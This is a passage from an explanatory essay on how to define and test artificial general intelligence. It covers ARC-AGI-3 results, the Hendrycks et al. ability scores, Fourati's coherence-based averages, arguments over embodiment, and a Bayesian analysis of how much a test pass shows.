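More reasoning usually helped with the Standard harness and made almost no difference with the Provider Adapter harness. Much of the models' apparent weakness was therefore in keeping track of earlier work, which better software largely fixed. People don't lose their train of thought after every move, so the Provider Adapter harness seems closer to how people played. The Standard harness is better for comparing models from different companies because it gives them all the same interface. ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to succeed with the Standard harness too. On that view, passing is necessary for general intelligence but not sufficient.

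Before the games came out, ARC Prize guessed that people would remain more efficient than AI even after AI learned to solve them. But GPT-6 Astra, using the Provider Adapter harness, learned the games more efficiently than people did, as measured by the number of actions taken. It used fewer actions than the median successful player on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average.

Despite GPT-6 Astra's success on the games, ARC Prize doesn't claim that the model is AGI. It had warned from the beginning that a perfect score wouldn't prove AGI. It now also stresses that the games have fixed rules and closed-ended goals, unlike much of the real world. ARC Prize had sounded more confident in *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, an earlier report on weaker models, which described the games as making the same demands as real-world tasks.

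Counting actions also covers only part of Chollet's definition, since it leaves out whatever the model learned in training. And the model that succeeded in the games did poorly with robot arms, completing 22.5% of RoboDojo's simulated trials and building a tower in only 2%. It had no chance to practise in those trials, so they don't measure how fast it could learn. But they show that a model can be better than people at learning unfamiliar games and still be much worse than them at stacking blocks.

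ARC Prize says it aims to measure the "residual gap" between current AI and AGI, and it designs harder tests as models improve, which resembles the CAPTCHA cycle. The cycle can still produce strong evidence of general intelligence if designers eventually can't find anything, despite trying hard, that people learn easily and machines don't. Passing any single version of the test is much weaker evidence.

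### Defining AGI by human abilities

A more recent proposal goes back to human tests but spreads the score over many abilities. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, define AGI as AI that can match or exceed the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Their reasoning is as follows:

1. People are the only existing example of general intelligence.
2. The Cattell-Horn-Carroll model is the best-supported account of human mental abilities.
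3. An AI system that matches a well-educated adult on all the cognitive abilities in the model is therefore generally intelligent.

They chose ten broad abilities and gave each a maximum of 10 points. A total of 100 counts as AGI.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
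| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

In August 2026, the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only these two models, so the scores are a poor guide to current systems. *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025) argues that most of the remaining work is ordinary research and engineering. Khoja, who also worked on the definition, gives a 50% chance that a model will score at least 95 by the end of 2028 and an 80% chance by the end of 2030.

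These forecasts don't apply to robot hands, because Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately left motor skill and touch out of their definition of AGI to measure the mind rather than the quality of its sensors and motors. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) lists the 16 broad abilities in a version of the model by Kevin McGrew, and notes that the definition, which McGrew co-authored, excludes six physical or sensory ones. Motor skill still accounts for one of the 100 points, given for moving a pointer, such as a virtual mouse, quickly and accurately. A system could therefore count as AGI and still score zero on Block Design because it had no hands.

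### Objections to the ability-factor definition

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects to adding up the abilities, because a total lets great strengths hide complete failures. He replaces the ordinary average with a family of averages,

$$M_p = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

where $s_i$ is the score on ability *i*. With *p* = 1 this is the ordinary average, and lower values of *p* punish weak areas more. At *p* = 0 it becomes the geometric mean, and at *p* = −1 the harmonic mean.

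The imaginary machine with five scaled scores of 19 and five of 1 is a good illustration. Scaled scores have no true zero, so the figures for lower values of *p* are only rough.

| | *p* = 1 | *p* = 0 | *p* = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person with ten scores of 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Machine with five 19s and five 1s | 10 | 4.4 | 1.9 |

The ordinary average treats the two as equal, as a full-scale IQ does. The other averages put the machine far behind.

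Fourati's final score is the average of $M_p$ between *p* = −1 and *p* = 1. GPT-5's score falls from 58% (a figure from an earlier version of the definition) to 24%, mainly because it scored zero on storing long-term memories. The formula may overcorrect, since a system with 100% on nine abilities and 0% on the tenth would score less than 40%. A brilliant person who could no longer form long-term memories would score just as low, though few people would say that person had lost most of their general intelligence.

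The penalty also depends on how zero scores are handled. A single zero makes the geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny positive number. This gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16%, which would fall to 8% if the number were a thousand times smaller. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest a simpler remedy of publishing the separate scores along with the total.

The rules about aids are also open to dispute. Hendrycks and colleagues don't let a model search outside documents to make up for poor memory, because they regard this as a workaround that hides the weakness. *a bad definition of agi*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, points out that GPT-5 could still reason step by step in writing, which arguably uses a strength in language to make up for a weakness in logic. It is unclear why only the first counts as a workaround. The same problem would arise for a robot in which a general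 model chose the cubes and a separate policy moved them. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) adds that the weights, the memory conditions and the method of combining scores are discretionary choices that could change the verdict.

Another LessWrong essay, *if your agi definition excludes most humans it sucks*, argues that any definition of general intelligence should include at least the average person. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that scoring 100% means mastering everything they test, which takes more than a college education. Few people would score that high, so a perfect score can't be necessary for general intelligence, although it might come close to being sufficient.

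### Whether general intelligence needs a body

Other researchers give physical action a much larger role. In 1991 Stevan Harnad proposed a Total Turing Test, in which a robot has to match people in what it does with its senses and body as well as in conversation. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) measures how general a system is with the formula

$$G = 0.5\,\bar{g}_{\text{cognitive}} + 0.5\,g_{\text{sensorimotor}}$$

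so a machine with perfect cognitive scores and no body would get only 50%.

Paralysed people are a difficult case for this view. The argument from their example is:

1. People who become paralysed don't become less intelligent.
2. If the ability to move were part of general intelligence, they would.
3. A system can therefore be generally intelligent without being able to handle objects.

People who have never been able to use their arms and legs can have normal intelligence, so learning by handling objects can't be essential to it. A defender of embodiment therefore can't explain the intelligence of people paralysed as adults just by pointing out that they had already learned about weight, balance and friction by handling things. But people who have never used their limbs still see, hear and grow up around people who act on the world, so their example doesn't show that intelligence could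 develop without any contact with physical things.

The argument refutes the claim that general intelligence requires passing the hands-on subtests, but a robot's failure can still be evidence that it lacks general intelligence. A paralysed person taking Block Design knows what to do and could tell a helper which cube to turn and where to put it. A robot may be able to move the cubes without knowing where they should go. In Butter-Bench, people controlling the same wheeled robot did far better than any model, so its body was good enough for the tasks. In BuilderBench, software did most of the seeing and moving for the models, but they still couldn't work out how to balance the T, a mistake that a lack of hands wouldn't explain in a person.

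Other failures are harder to interpret. When GPT-6 Astra's arm knocked over a tower, the model might have misjudged the distance or planned a bad path. Alternatively, the software might have carried out a sensible command badly, and only that failure would resemble paralysis.

Chollet's definition suggests also comparing how quickly the robot and a person operating the arm by remote control improve with practice. If the person soon built the patterns and the robot still failed after the same amount of practice, the robot would be worse at learning a new physical skill. That matters if general intelligence includes learning whatever people can learn.

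### How much evidence a score would provide

A test can provide good evidence without being necessary or sufficient. Its value depends on how much more often generally intelligent systems pass than other systems do. If *G* means that a system is generally intelligent, then

$$\frac{P(G \mid \text{pass})}{P(\text{not } G \mid \text{pass})} = \frac{P(G)}{P(\text{not } G)} \times \frac{P(\text{pass} \mid G)}{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{not } G)}$$

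Suppose, using invented figures, that somebody thinks a system has a 10% chance of being generally intelligent, and that 90% of generally intelligent systems would pass a certain test. If the test consists only of typed verbal questions, perhaps 60% of other systems would pass too. A pass would then raise the probability that the system is generally intelligent only from 10% to 14%.

Suppose the test is a complete battery with new items and human time limits, and a single robot has to get an average score on every subtest without new parts or programs. If only 5% of systems without general intelligence could do that, a pass would raise the probability that the robot has general intelligence to 67%. Special preparation would weaken the evidence, because engineers could pass with a narrow system by training one policy for cubes and another for pencils.

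However, many generally intelligent systems might fail a test that requires handling objects because their arms were clumsy or their software was slow. If only 20% of generally intelligent systems and 5% of other systems passed the complete battery, a pass would still raise the probability that a system is generally intelligent from 10% to 31%, while a failure would lower it only to about 9%.
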